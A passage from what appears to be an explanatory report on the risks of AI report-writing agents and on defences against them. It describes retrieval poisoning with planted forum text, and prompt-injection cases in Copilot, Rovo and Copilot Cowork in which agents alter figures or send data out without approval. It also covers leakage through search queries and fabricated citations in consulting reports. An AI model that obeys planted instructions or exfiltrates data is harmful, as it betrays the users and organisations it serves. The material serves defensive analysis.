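| Report named it, counting only runs where the text reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's headline figure of 38% to 51% comes from the bottom row. It is the share of reports that mention the invented product in runs where the altered text reached the agent, as the introduction correctly states. The abstract wrongly describes it as the share that cite the planted content. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mention the product. Citing the altered page is not necessarily a failure, because the page also contains genuine comments.

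The agents in this test saw only search snippets of about 25 words, so the planted text made up a large part of each altered result. In another test, they received complete Reddit threads, with a longer planted passage at the end of up to three pages per topic. The passage was at most 4% of everything they retrieved, but when it reached them, they still named the invented product in 30% to 53% of their reports.

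Success varied by topic. With one altered page, the agents that received the text recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of cases, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so these rates are rough.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported real attempts of this kind. The team then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. In 46 of the resulting reports, the agent mentioned a compound that does not exist.

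These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might be harder to fool. The team did not test the attack on commercial agents, because that would have required planting false text on the live web, but it did count those agents' citations for the same 176 questions. Pages written by the public made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so Google's agent is probably more exposed to this kind of poisoning.

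Citation checks do not catch a planted statement, because the cited page does contain it. The citation is faithful, and the claim would count as grounded under DeepHalluBench. A second model that reviews the report against the same sources would also find support for the claim.

### Blocking sites and filtering text

The Cornell team tried defences at three points in the process. The simplest stopped Co-STORM from retrieving anything from eight sites that accept public contributions. This blocks any poisoned text on those sites, but an attacker can still use other sites that the public can edit, or break into ordinary ones.

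Blocking had little effect on the team's measures. The average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the number of sources per question from 12.5 to 10.2. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking degrades the reports, and argue that their scores are not sensitive enough to show the loss of first-hand experience. That may be true for restaurants, but a forum would add little about notice periods in the six contracts, so the manager could block these sites and lose almost nothing useful.

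The next defence was to filter what the agent retrieves. Some filters look for unnatural wording because certain older attacks produced garbled text. Here the planted text was more fluent than the genuine comments, so these filters would tend to remove the genuine ones. Three such detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A language model could also screen each search result for signs of manipulation. The team estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it screened only pages with public contributions, and 33% to 61% if it screened every result. They did not measure how much poisoning the screening would catch, so their conclusion that none of the defences works without lowering quality goes beyond what they tested, at least for this defence.

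The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Poisoned reports had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to clean reports on the same question, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison may overstate how hard detection is, because reports on the same question are naturally more alike than reports on different ones. But a real user has no clean version to compare, and a plausibility check has very little to detect when the only change is one added recommendation.

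### Hidden instructions in Microsoft's assistants

Poisoning corrupts the information an agent relies on, while prompt injection can also change its actions. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the flaw as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

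The employee did not have to click on anything, according to *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), an article on the security news site The Hacker News. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when the article was published, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot already had access to emails, documents and Teams chats so that it could do its job. The EchoLeak flaw let text from an outsider influence an assistant with an employee's access. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* recorded another Copilot flaw in almost the same words, so fixing EchoLeak had not ended the problem.

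En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by Håkon Måløy, describes a case from July 2026 that is closer to report writing. An employee uses a market analysis from a website as a source for a financial report in Copilot for Word. Text hidden in the analysis makes Copilot alter the company's own figures in the report. Copilot also copies the hidden text into the report, so the same thing can happen again if a colleague later uses that report as a source, even without the original analysis.

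Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026 and tried two fixes. In April, a new editing feature stopped the original version of the attack, but Måløy soon got a different version to work. In July, Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6, an even newer model. When the post appeared on 28 July, this type of attack still had no robust fix, so Måløy described the danger without publishing the text that triggers it.

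A rule against sending data out would not have helped in this example, because no data left the company. A program that checks the report's figures against the company's accounts would catch the altered numbers, whether they came from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

### Why an uploaded file is not automatically safe

A file is not necessarily more trustworthy than a web page just because the user chose it. The agent can tell from an upload only who supplied the file. The purchasing manager uploaded the six contracts, but the suppliers probably drafted most of them, and each supplier has an interest in what the report recommends.

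PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test of Rovo, the Atlassian assistant that includes Rovo Deep Research. A user uploaded a guide with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo did so, but it also sent the contents of tickets and internal Confluence pages to an outside server without asking for approval. The chat later showed only the suggested ticket changes.

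This happened even when the organisation had switched off web search, because the setting left Rovo with a separate tool for opening web addresses. AI-Q's data-source selection leaves a similar gap. A sandbox for generated code would not have helped either, because the data left through one of the assistant's ordinary tools.

PromptArmor sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody else had reproduced the result with web search switched off. A second firm, Varonis, independently got Rovo to send out data by a different route, a link. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July 2026. PromptArmor had reported the uploaded-file problem in May and said Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August. Neither firm reported an attack on a real organisation.

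A few months earlier, an unofficial post on Atlassian's community forum, *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, had answered "No", arguing that Rovo treats a file's contents as data and checks the user's permissions. The permission checks did not prevent the leak in PromptArmor's test, because the user was allowed to see everything Rovo sent out.

Adversaries already hide instructions for AI systems in documents. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a litigant in the United States hid text in a court filing to make any AI system reading it take his side. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. A law firm that gave the filing to its own agent to summarize would also have given it the hidden text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino,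 2026) reports hidden instructions in real phishing emails too.

Having a person read the file first offers limited protection, because the person and the agent may not see the same text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants a mathematics quiz as a PDF. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the file also contained a problem that no reader could see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. A harness could avoid this by reading an image of each page instead of the text stored in the file, but that would not stop visible instructions.

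A file from a colleague is not necessarily safer. In the Word example, the second victim received an ordinary internal report from someone they knew.

### What an agent's own searches reveal

An agent can leak private information even when every source is honest. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web while working with a company's private documents. They assumed that an observer, such as a search provider, could see all the agent's web queries in order but none of the private files. They had a language model play this observer and try to work out the company's secrets from the queries.

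In one example, an agent has to find how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a grocery company called Lee's Market. It searches the web twice for the figure. The answer, 15%, is in a private document, and the next question requires a third web search that includes that number. No single query reveals the company's traffic growth, but an observer who sees all three can infer it. The paper calls this the mosaic effect.

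The test has 1,001 chains of short questions, most of which alternate between private files and the web. The private files describe three invented companies. A run counts as a leak if the observer recovers all or part of at least one private fact.

All six open models in the test often leaked private information. Telling them to protect it had a large effect on Gemma4-31B and almost none on StepFun-3.5-Flash. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the instruction reduced leaks from 34.0% to 25.5% of runs, mainly because the agent searched the web less.

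The team then trained Qwen3-4B in two ways, once for accuracy alone and once for both accuracy and privacy.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains fully solved | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for accuracy and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Accuracy and privacy, plus the privacy instruction | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Accuracy and privacy, plus a filter that removes all names from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

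Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse, because the agent learned to search more, which gave the observer more information. Training for privacy as well removed most of the leaks and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The filter removed most of the rest but lowered accuracy by another 5.5 points, because some searches need a name.

The training used a second model that estimates *P*, the probability that a set of queries reveals something private. After each new batch of queries *w*, it calculates two costs:

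direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

*W* is the new batch together with recent earlier ones. The penalty is the larger of the two costs.

Suppose an agent searches for news about the company's freight carrier, and the model estimates the probability of a leak at 0.3. The agent then searches for whether a 7% annual increase is normal in refrigerated freight, which scores 0.4 by itself. Together the searches score 0.9, because they suggest that this carrier is raising the company's price by 7%. The second search has a direct penalty of 0 because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. Its mosaic penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent's reward for that search falls by 0.4.

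After this training, the agent still made more web queries per chain than the untrained model (5.1, compared with 3.8). But the share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

Leakage also depends on how capable the observer reading the queries is. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, replaced the original observer on a sample of 100 chains, measured leaks rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained agent and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the one trained for privacy. A company that tests its agent against a weak observer may therefore underestimate what a stronger one could learn.

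These results are not estimates of everyday leakage, because Gurung and colleagues built the questions so that web searches would depend on private facts, and their observer sees every query from a task with no other traffic mixed in. The agents also gave short answers instead of writing reports, and the privacy training covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The design of the questions does suggest keeping web research separate from private research. The team built new chains because, in an existing set of business research tasks, the agent could do the two separately and so had little reason to leak. The manager's report could often work the same way. One subagent could research general freight prices without access to the contracts, while another reads the contracts without access to the web. The lead agent would combine their findings but have no web search of its own.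 This would rule out web searches that depend on a contract clause, such as checking whether a 7% increase is normal, unless the manager chose to allow them.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Model makers have tried to reduce prompt injection through training. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes three methods. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. Instruction Hierarchy trains the model to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. SecAlign trains it to prefer the user's task over a planted one.

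These methods help, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that instruction hierarchies reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and that researchers have tested them mainly on models outside a working agent. It also cites an older benchmark of 1,054 test cases, in which about one attack in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4.

More recent figures are lower. Anthropic reports that about 1% of attacks still succeed after its defences, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of success, an agent that read 100 hostile documents would have a 63% chance of obeying at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker can reuse one that works. In PromptArmor's tests of another Microsoft assistant, Copilot Cowork, the same planted text worked in all five trials.

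### Limiting what the agent can do

Training leaves some risk, so other defences limit the damage when the model follows the wrong text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes two systems that enforce limits outside the model. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and uses it to set the permitted steps and the movement of data. It restricts how untrusted text can affect either. Fides labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and tracks the labels as the agent plans.

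In the six-contract example, CaMeL's approach would let the freight file supply a notice period but not add a step that sends an email. With labels like those in Fides, the harness could also block a web search that contains a confidential price, so labels could help prevent accidental leaks as well as attacks.

A research agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads. Clause 14.2 refers to Schedule 4, which refers to a side letter. A rule that stopped documents from influencing the plan would also stop the agent from finding the right deadline. A more workable rule might let a contract determine which other files in the same folder the agent opens, but never which outside address it contacts.

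Other designs have one model read untrusted text while only a separate model can act. *Twin Agent* (2026) finds that this separation improves security significantly but can make agents much less useful. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that isolating documents makes it harder to combine information from several sources. This is probably the main drawback for reports, since a task like ranking six contracts depends on combining information from all of them. The reading model can also still pass on a false summary, so the separation protects the company's files better than it protects the report's accuracy.

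Another safeguard is to ask the user before the agent sends anything out. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork will ask before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that messages to the user's own account went out without approval. Opening such a message could send links to private files to an outsider. The display of the agent's actions did not show the message's content, so a user who checked the display would have found nothing wrong.

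PromptArmor's test also gives little reason to expect a stronger model to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for files more thoroughly than the default setting, which switched between that model and a smaller one, and so it leaked more documents.

An approval step has to cover every way the agent can send information out, including messages to the user's own account and web addresses the agent composes, and show the user what will be sent. But nobody will read 100 search queries for one report. A harness could ask for approval only when a search contains a name or figure from a private file, which would leave the user far fewer to check.

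## Invented references in consulting firms' reports

Since 2025, academics, journalists and a seller of detection software have found false references, including some to papers that nobody wrote, in reports by the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the consulting company Accenture. Governments paid for two of the reports. The firms published the others themselves, at least some of them to attract clients.

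These incidents are weak evidence about report-writing agents in particular. Deloitte named the model service it had used in one case, but for most of the documents the public does not know which AI tool the staff used, if any. The accounts also do not attribute any of the documents to an agent that plans, searches and revises its own draft. The incidents are better evidence about how firms check references, because nobody at the firm can have opened a nonexistent source before the document went out.

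### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report that it had bought from Deloitte for $290,000. The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for enforcing the conditions of welfare payments. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told news outlets that the report was "full of fabricated references". According to Fortune (2025), these included nonexistent academic papers and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

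The department announced that Deloitte had "confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect" and would refund part of the fee. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, adds that the revised version disclosed Deloitte's use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. Companies can use Azure OpenAI for anything from a chat window to an automated agent, so the disclosure does not show what the staff asked the model to do.

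The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on its health workforce, which the government published in May 2025. In November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the report cited invented papers, some of them to support cost-effectiveness analyses, and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One invented paper listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, among its seven authors, but she had worked with only three of the other six. Real names from the right field make an invented reference look plausible, and a reviewer who recognises them may be less inclined to look the paper up.

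Deloitte Canada told Paoli that it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections". It said staff had not used AI to write the report, but had used it "selectively" to support some of the research citations. Neither side had announced a refund when Paoli's article appeared.

### KPMG's examples of AI agents

The next findings came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations. In May 2026 it examined a 2025 report by EY Canada. Raconteur reports that, by GPTZero's count, 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that do not exist, and another four "may not exist online". EY withdrew the report, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

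A month later GPTZero turned to KPMG's *Total Experience*, a report from October 2025 that summarises the firm's annual study of customer experience. All 45 of its citations support case studies of how companies and public bodies in different countries use AI. In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the investigators sorted the citations by whether they matched a real source, and then by whether that source supported the case study. Combining their two lists gives the following counts:

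| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | – |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Too vague to identify | – | – | – | 12 |

GPTZero uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense here. For all 16 citations it labelled that way, it found a real page that KPMG had probably meant, but whose title, and often author or date, differed from those in the citation. Ten of those pages supported the claim at least in part. Of the five citations that passed, only one fully supported its claim. The numbers are small, but they show why a reader cannot judge a claim by how accurate its citation looks.

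GPTZero also applies the labels "unsure" and "hallucination" inconsistently. It gives a wrong title and author as the reason for several "hallucination" verdicts and for one "unsure" verdict.

The false claims are more serious than the garbled titles. KPMG wrote that the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. The closest match for the cited source is a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In the source on the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are human employees. *Total Experience* also said that the health service in Greater Manchester used AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions, but the announcement it cited was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

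The Financial Times verified the errors. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. According to Futurism, KPMG removed the report from its websites after learning of the false claims.

GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agents in each market, and that the tool produced them whether or not they existed. If so, the tool behaved like the agents in the study by Yu and colleagues, which filled gaps in a required structure with unsupported material. This explanation is a guess, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

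Before KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. KPMG's false claims, like planted text, could pass a citation check in any report that quoted them accurately.

### PwC's "Citizen Pulse"

In July 2026, GPTZero published its findings on four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026 about AI, electric vehicles and government services. The Financial Times also verified the findings, and *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) covered them on 29 July. According to International Accounting Bulletin, PwC had meant the reports to help its partners win consulting work.

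In a later instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero identified only four citations across four reports that meet its own definition of a fake. Most of the errors it documented involve real sources cited for claims they do not contain. One report put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. GPTZero suggests that the 13 million came from the agency's count of electric cars sold. Another report cited a web page about packaging laws for a claim about batteries.

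*Transforming Governance*, a 2025 PwC report, promotes the firm's Citizen Pulse system, which supposedly analyses data from public services in real time. PwC wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. The footnotes cite three official websites and a software company's press release, none of which mentions Citizen Pulse. GPTZero concludes that PwC "appears to have hallucinated" a product and four government customers. But GPTZero also found signs that PwC Australia ran surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, which makes this conclusion less certain. PwC may have used the name of a real survey for a system that no government has bought.

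One link in the report on electric-vehicle security has a tag naming ChatGPT as its origin. This is good evidence that somebody found the link with ChatGPT, but it does not show who or what wrote the surrounding text. PwC told the Financial Times that it has "quality control processes" and expects its staff to follow them, but TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* found no explanation of how the errors had occurred. The Decoder reported that PwC Middle East was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

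### Accenture and "human error"

The Accenture case, from November 2026, is the most disputed. The main document is a 2025 policy paper on AI in African agriculture by Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain. GPTZero flagged 15 of its 89 citations. It also flagged 16 of the 156 citations in two 2026 research papers by Accenture researchers, which were not official company publications.

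These add up to the 31 in the headline of Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026). The article itself warns against calling them all fake, because GPTZero also flags real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author. A safer description is 31 citations that GPTZero flagged as faulty.

Some errors went beyond the references. The agriculture paper, which was about African farming, stated that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

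Accenture told the Financial Times that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources. But Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times article, reports that one of GPTZero's founders said most of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination.

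Neither side has published enough to settle whether a person or a model confused the two continents, and either could have made the mistake. The sentence about cocoa is wrong in both cases, so the cause matters less to a reader of the paper than to Accenture. The stakes for the firm are high because, according to Sina, it had been chosen in September as an independent assessor of the safety of Anthropic's models.

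### Missing studies behind a US health policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services began to require every recipient of its grants for preventing teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two health and education groups sued in July. The U.S. District Court (2026) calls body literacy a "nebulous concept" that seems to favour fertility and marriage over well-tested contraception.

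The department's funding notices cited seven studies in support of body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked for each one and set out the results in a sworn declaration, which Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) itemises:

- Two of the articles do not exist in any journal.
- Three name real authors but the wrong journals. Those authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere.
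- She did not challenge the other two.

The similar articles did not support the department's claims either. For example, the department cited one of them, about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, to support a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex.

One side of a lawsuit supplied this evidence, but Judge Christopher Cooper accepted the main point. He wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not identify an AI tool or establish that the department had used one.

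In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), the judge blocked the policy until a final ruling. The citations were one issue within the wider question of whether the department had imposed conditions that Congress did not intend, or that were unreasonable or unexplained. But the order did not restore the grants that the department had cancelled in June, as Langreo (2026) notes in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*.

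### How far to trust GPTZero's counts

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and its articles on KPMG and PwC end by inviting readers to try its citation checker. But it publishes its verdicts on individual citations, so others can check them.

The checker, which is separate from GPTZero's better-known detector of AI-written text, searches the web and academic databases for each cited source. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that the checker is more than 99% accurate. In its article on KPMG, GPTZero writes more specifically that the checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but produces false alarms more often, because it flags anything it cannot find online. An old government document that exists only on paper could therefore look like an invention. GPTZero says that it checked the flagged Accenture citations by hand.

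It is harder to tell whether AI wrote the text itself. GPTZero's detector gives an 84% probability that *Transforming Governance* is entirely AI-generated, or 100% if the references are left out. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested this detector and three others, and found that commercial detectors did much better than open-source ones, which mistook up to 78% of human text for AI writing. Even a good detector cannot show how a particular footnote went wrong, because either a person or an AI could have added a false reference to text the other wrote.

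People made plenty of citation errors before language models, the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini told *Nature*. Still, AI is probably responsible for much of the recent increase. Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* in which the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers rose twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, to about 57 in every 10,000 papers.

None of this gives an error rate for consulting reports in general. GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC reports with an automated search for suspicious citations, and the firms may have published many other reports whose references are sound.

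### Which check would have caught each error

For any reference, a reviewer can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim matters to the conclusion. The table lists some of the errors and the question that would have exposed each one.

| Document | Error | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Invented academic papers | Does the source exist? |
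| Deloitte, Australia | Invented quotation from a judgment | Does it support the claim? |
| Deloitte, Canada | Invented papers under real names | Does the source exist? |
| KPMG | Press release from 2019 cited for AI agents | Does it support the claim? |
| PwC | 13 million charging points instead of 3.58 million | Does it support the claim? |
| Accenture | Study of African cocoa cited for Latin America | Does it support the claim? |
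| US health department | Study of adults cited for adolescents | Does it support the claim? |

Software can do most of the work of checking whether a source exists. The citation check in NVIDIA's AI-Q, for example, would delete a citation to a paper that none of the agent's tools had returned. But it might leave the unsupported sentence in the report, and it would pass nearly all of PwC's references, because the pages they cite exist.

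Checking whether a source supports a claim means opening it and looking for the particular fact, which for the charging points is one number. This takes longer when the reference is vague. KPMG's endnotes had no web addresses, and GPTZero's investigators could not identify the source for 12 of the 45. A client could reject such references because nobody can check them, without judging whether they are true.

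Deloitte Canada said its corrections did not affect its findings, yet the *Independent* had traced invented papers to the cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte could be right if other evidence leads to the same result, but to show this, it would have to repeat the analyses without the invented papers and publish both sets of figures.

In the US case, the evidence was important to the decision. By law, 75% of the grant money is for programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective. The department admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, so it had little besides the evidence to rely on.

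The purchasing manager's first freight paragraph would have passed all three checks. A reviewer who only follows a report's references will not find a document the agent never opened, such as Schedule 4.

### Who answers for the report

The organisation whose name was on the document had to deal with the errors, whatever had caused them. What it had to do depended on who had been harmed. The Australian government, a paying client, got some of its money back. Readers of KPMG's and PwC's reports had paid nothing, so they could expect at most a withdrawal or a correction. The companies that KPMG had misdescribed could dispute its claims in the press. The US health department had to answer to a court because it had used its citations to justify conditions on public money.

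The firms also held people responsible. Accenture blamed human error, and PwC pointed to procedures its staff should have followed. Neither firm has published a record of who checked the references or which sources they opened.

These remedies applied only to particular documents and were imposed or offered after outsiders had found the errors. They do not amount to a general rule on disclosing the use of AI. Other professions are still working out their response. Several academic publishers told Nature that they were exploring or building tools to screen references, but they had not decided what to do about papers already published. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) describes hallucinations as a problem that even the largest accounting firms have not brought under control.

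In both Deloitte cases, the public learned about the use of AI only after someone found false references. Earlier disclosure would have warned the clients to look more closely, but naming the model or service would not have told them where to look. A more useful note would list the tasks the AI did and the sources a person has opened. For the six contracts, it might read: "An AI agent searched the files and drafted every section. I have read clause 14.2 and Schedule 4 of the freight contract. I have not checked the payroll or laboratory contracts."

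## Supervising the agent while it works and after

After the agent has finished, a person can check its work and list the clauses they have read in a note. The purchasing manager can also step in earlier, by changing the plan or sending the agent instructions during the run. The agent can help by marking the claims it is least sure of. These methods take less time than checking a whole report, but researchers have tested them less than the product pages might suggest.

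### Questions before the search starts

Reading a plan takes a minute or two. The most valuable step in the plan for the six contracts was step 2, in which the agent would look for schedules, side letters and amendments. If that step were missing, a manager who knows that freight contracts often have schedules would add it, but one who doesn't would probably approve the plan without it.

An agent can make the manager's job easier by asking questions. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They had a model shorten the 100 requests in DeepResearch Bench, each of which is paired with a finished report, by 10% to 90%. Seven models then ran LangChain's agent on each shortened request, once alone and once with permission to ask questions. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the paired report and answered in general terms about what the user wanted. Each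 new report's score is the average of five measures of how closely it matches the paired one.

Questions raised the score by 6.39 points on average, with gains ranging from 3.37 for GPT-5.1 to 10.96 for Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model. Reports got closer to the target in 74.4% of cases and further from it in 19.9%. Feng and colleagues do not estimate how much scores vary between repeated runs, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

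On 30 of the tasks, they also let two of the models ask questions at only one stage.

| When the agent could ask | Rounds of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| While planning | 1 | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During the research | 3 | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 1 | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 5 | 78.39 | 63.23 |

One round of questions at the planning stage helped more than three rounds during the research. It produced about 90% of the gain from asking at every stage for Llama, and about 44% for Gemini. A manager with time for only one exchange should have it before the search begins.

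The questions added modestly to the user's work and to running costs. Depending on the model, the agent asked between 1.1 and 4.6 rounds of questions per report, and the simulated user's replies averaged roughly 80 to 95 words. Running costs rose most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from $0.99 to $2.22 per report, and by less than 12 cents for most of the other models. More questions did not reliably bring larger gains. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points from about one round, while Qwen3-235B gained 5.71 from about three.

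These gains probably overstate what a real user would see. The experimenters had removed details from the requests, and the questions recovered some of them, so a user who writes a full request has less to gain. When two people answered the questions for ten of the tasks, the score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user. The score also measures only whether the report resembles the one the user wanted. A report that wrongly gives 30 days for the freight contract could score well if the target made the same mistake.

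### A message in the middle of a run

If a manager noticed during a run that the agent had misunderstood the request, most agents available in 2025 had to start again. *Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system designed by Salesforce handles corrections while it works. Salesforce's agent had the highest rate of grounding errors in DeepHalluBench.

The agent keeps its plan in a file called todo.md, which the user can see. It starts with three to five tasks and adds more after each round of searching. Every task has a priority, a status and a label for its origin. A message from the user passes through these steps:

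1. The harness puts the message in a queue, and the searches already under way continue.
2. If several messages are waiting, a model condenses them into their main instructions.
3. When the round ends, the reflection step reads the instructions alongside the findings and the current list.
4. The model adds, cancels or reorders tasks. It can also exclude certain terms from later searches.
5. The harness removes a message from the queue once the list reflects it. Messages that arrive during the reflection step wait for the next round.

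Suppose the manager sees the agent planning to research market rates and writes: "Check every schedule and side letter. Leave out market rates." The list might change like this:

| Task | Origin | Priority | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check schedules and side letters for changes to notice | User's message | 10 | – | Waiting |
| Find the notice period in each contract | Request | 9 | In progress | Done |
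| Find how each price changes on renewal | Request | 9 | Waiting | Waiting |
| Find typical freight rates | Gap found by the agent | 7 | Waiting | Cancelled |

The new task goes to the top of the list because tasks from the user's messages outrank all others. The delay should be short, since the agent averaged about seven tool calls per round in its recorded runs. Condensing several messages into one is riskier, because a model could drop a condition such as "only for contracts that renew in 2027". The manager can check for this by reading the new list.

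The list is less useful for noticing mistakes. "Find the notice period in each contract" is marked done whether the agent found 30 days or 90. To send the right correction, the manager has to already know about the schedules or read the findings as they arrive.

Salesforce's benchmark results do not show whether steering helps, because Prabhakar and colleagues switched it off for all of them. Without it, the agent scored 49.86 on DeepResearch Bench and beat OpenAI's agent in 71.57% of comparisons on DeepConsult. The researchers also report internal user studies with a 98% task completion rate, a satisfaction score of 4.8 out of 5 and a halving of the time needed to reach an insight. These figures are weak evidence because the researchers do not give the number of participants or describe the comparison.

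The best indirect evidence comes from IDRBench, where the agent's questions during the research raised the score by 1.6 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Llama (middle row of the table). But the agent decided what to ask in that test, whereas Salesforce's system relies on the user to spot the problem.

### Confidence marks and calibration

An agent could also direct the manager to the claims that most need checking. The agent in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) attaches a confidence score to individual claims. It splits the report into small questions and gives each to a search model that reasons, searches and reads in turn. A specially trained part of the model updates the score as evidence comes in. In the paper's sample report, scores above 6 mean high confidence and scores below 4 mean low confidence.

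The paper includes one full run, on the principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping. The score was 3 after the first search. It rose to 8 after the model opened one of the results, although the page's text, as printed in the paper, is the same sentence the search had already returned. The score then rose and fell over three more searches and ended at 7.

The finished report has marks such as these:

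| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Duan avoids companies he does not fully understand | 8 |
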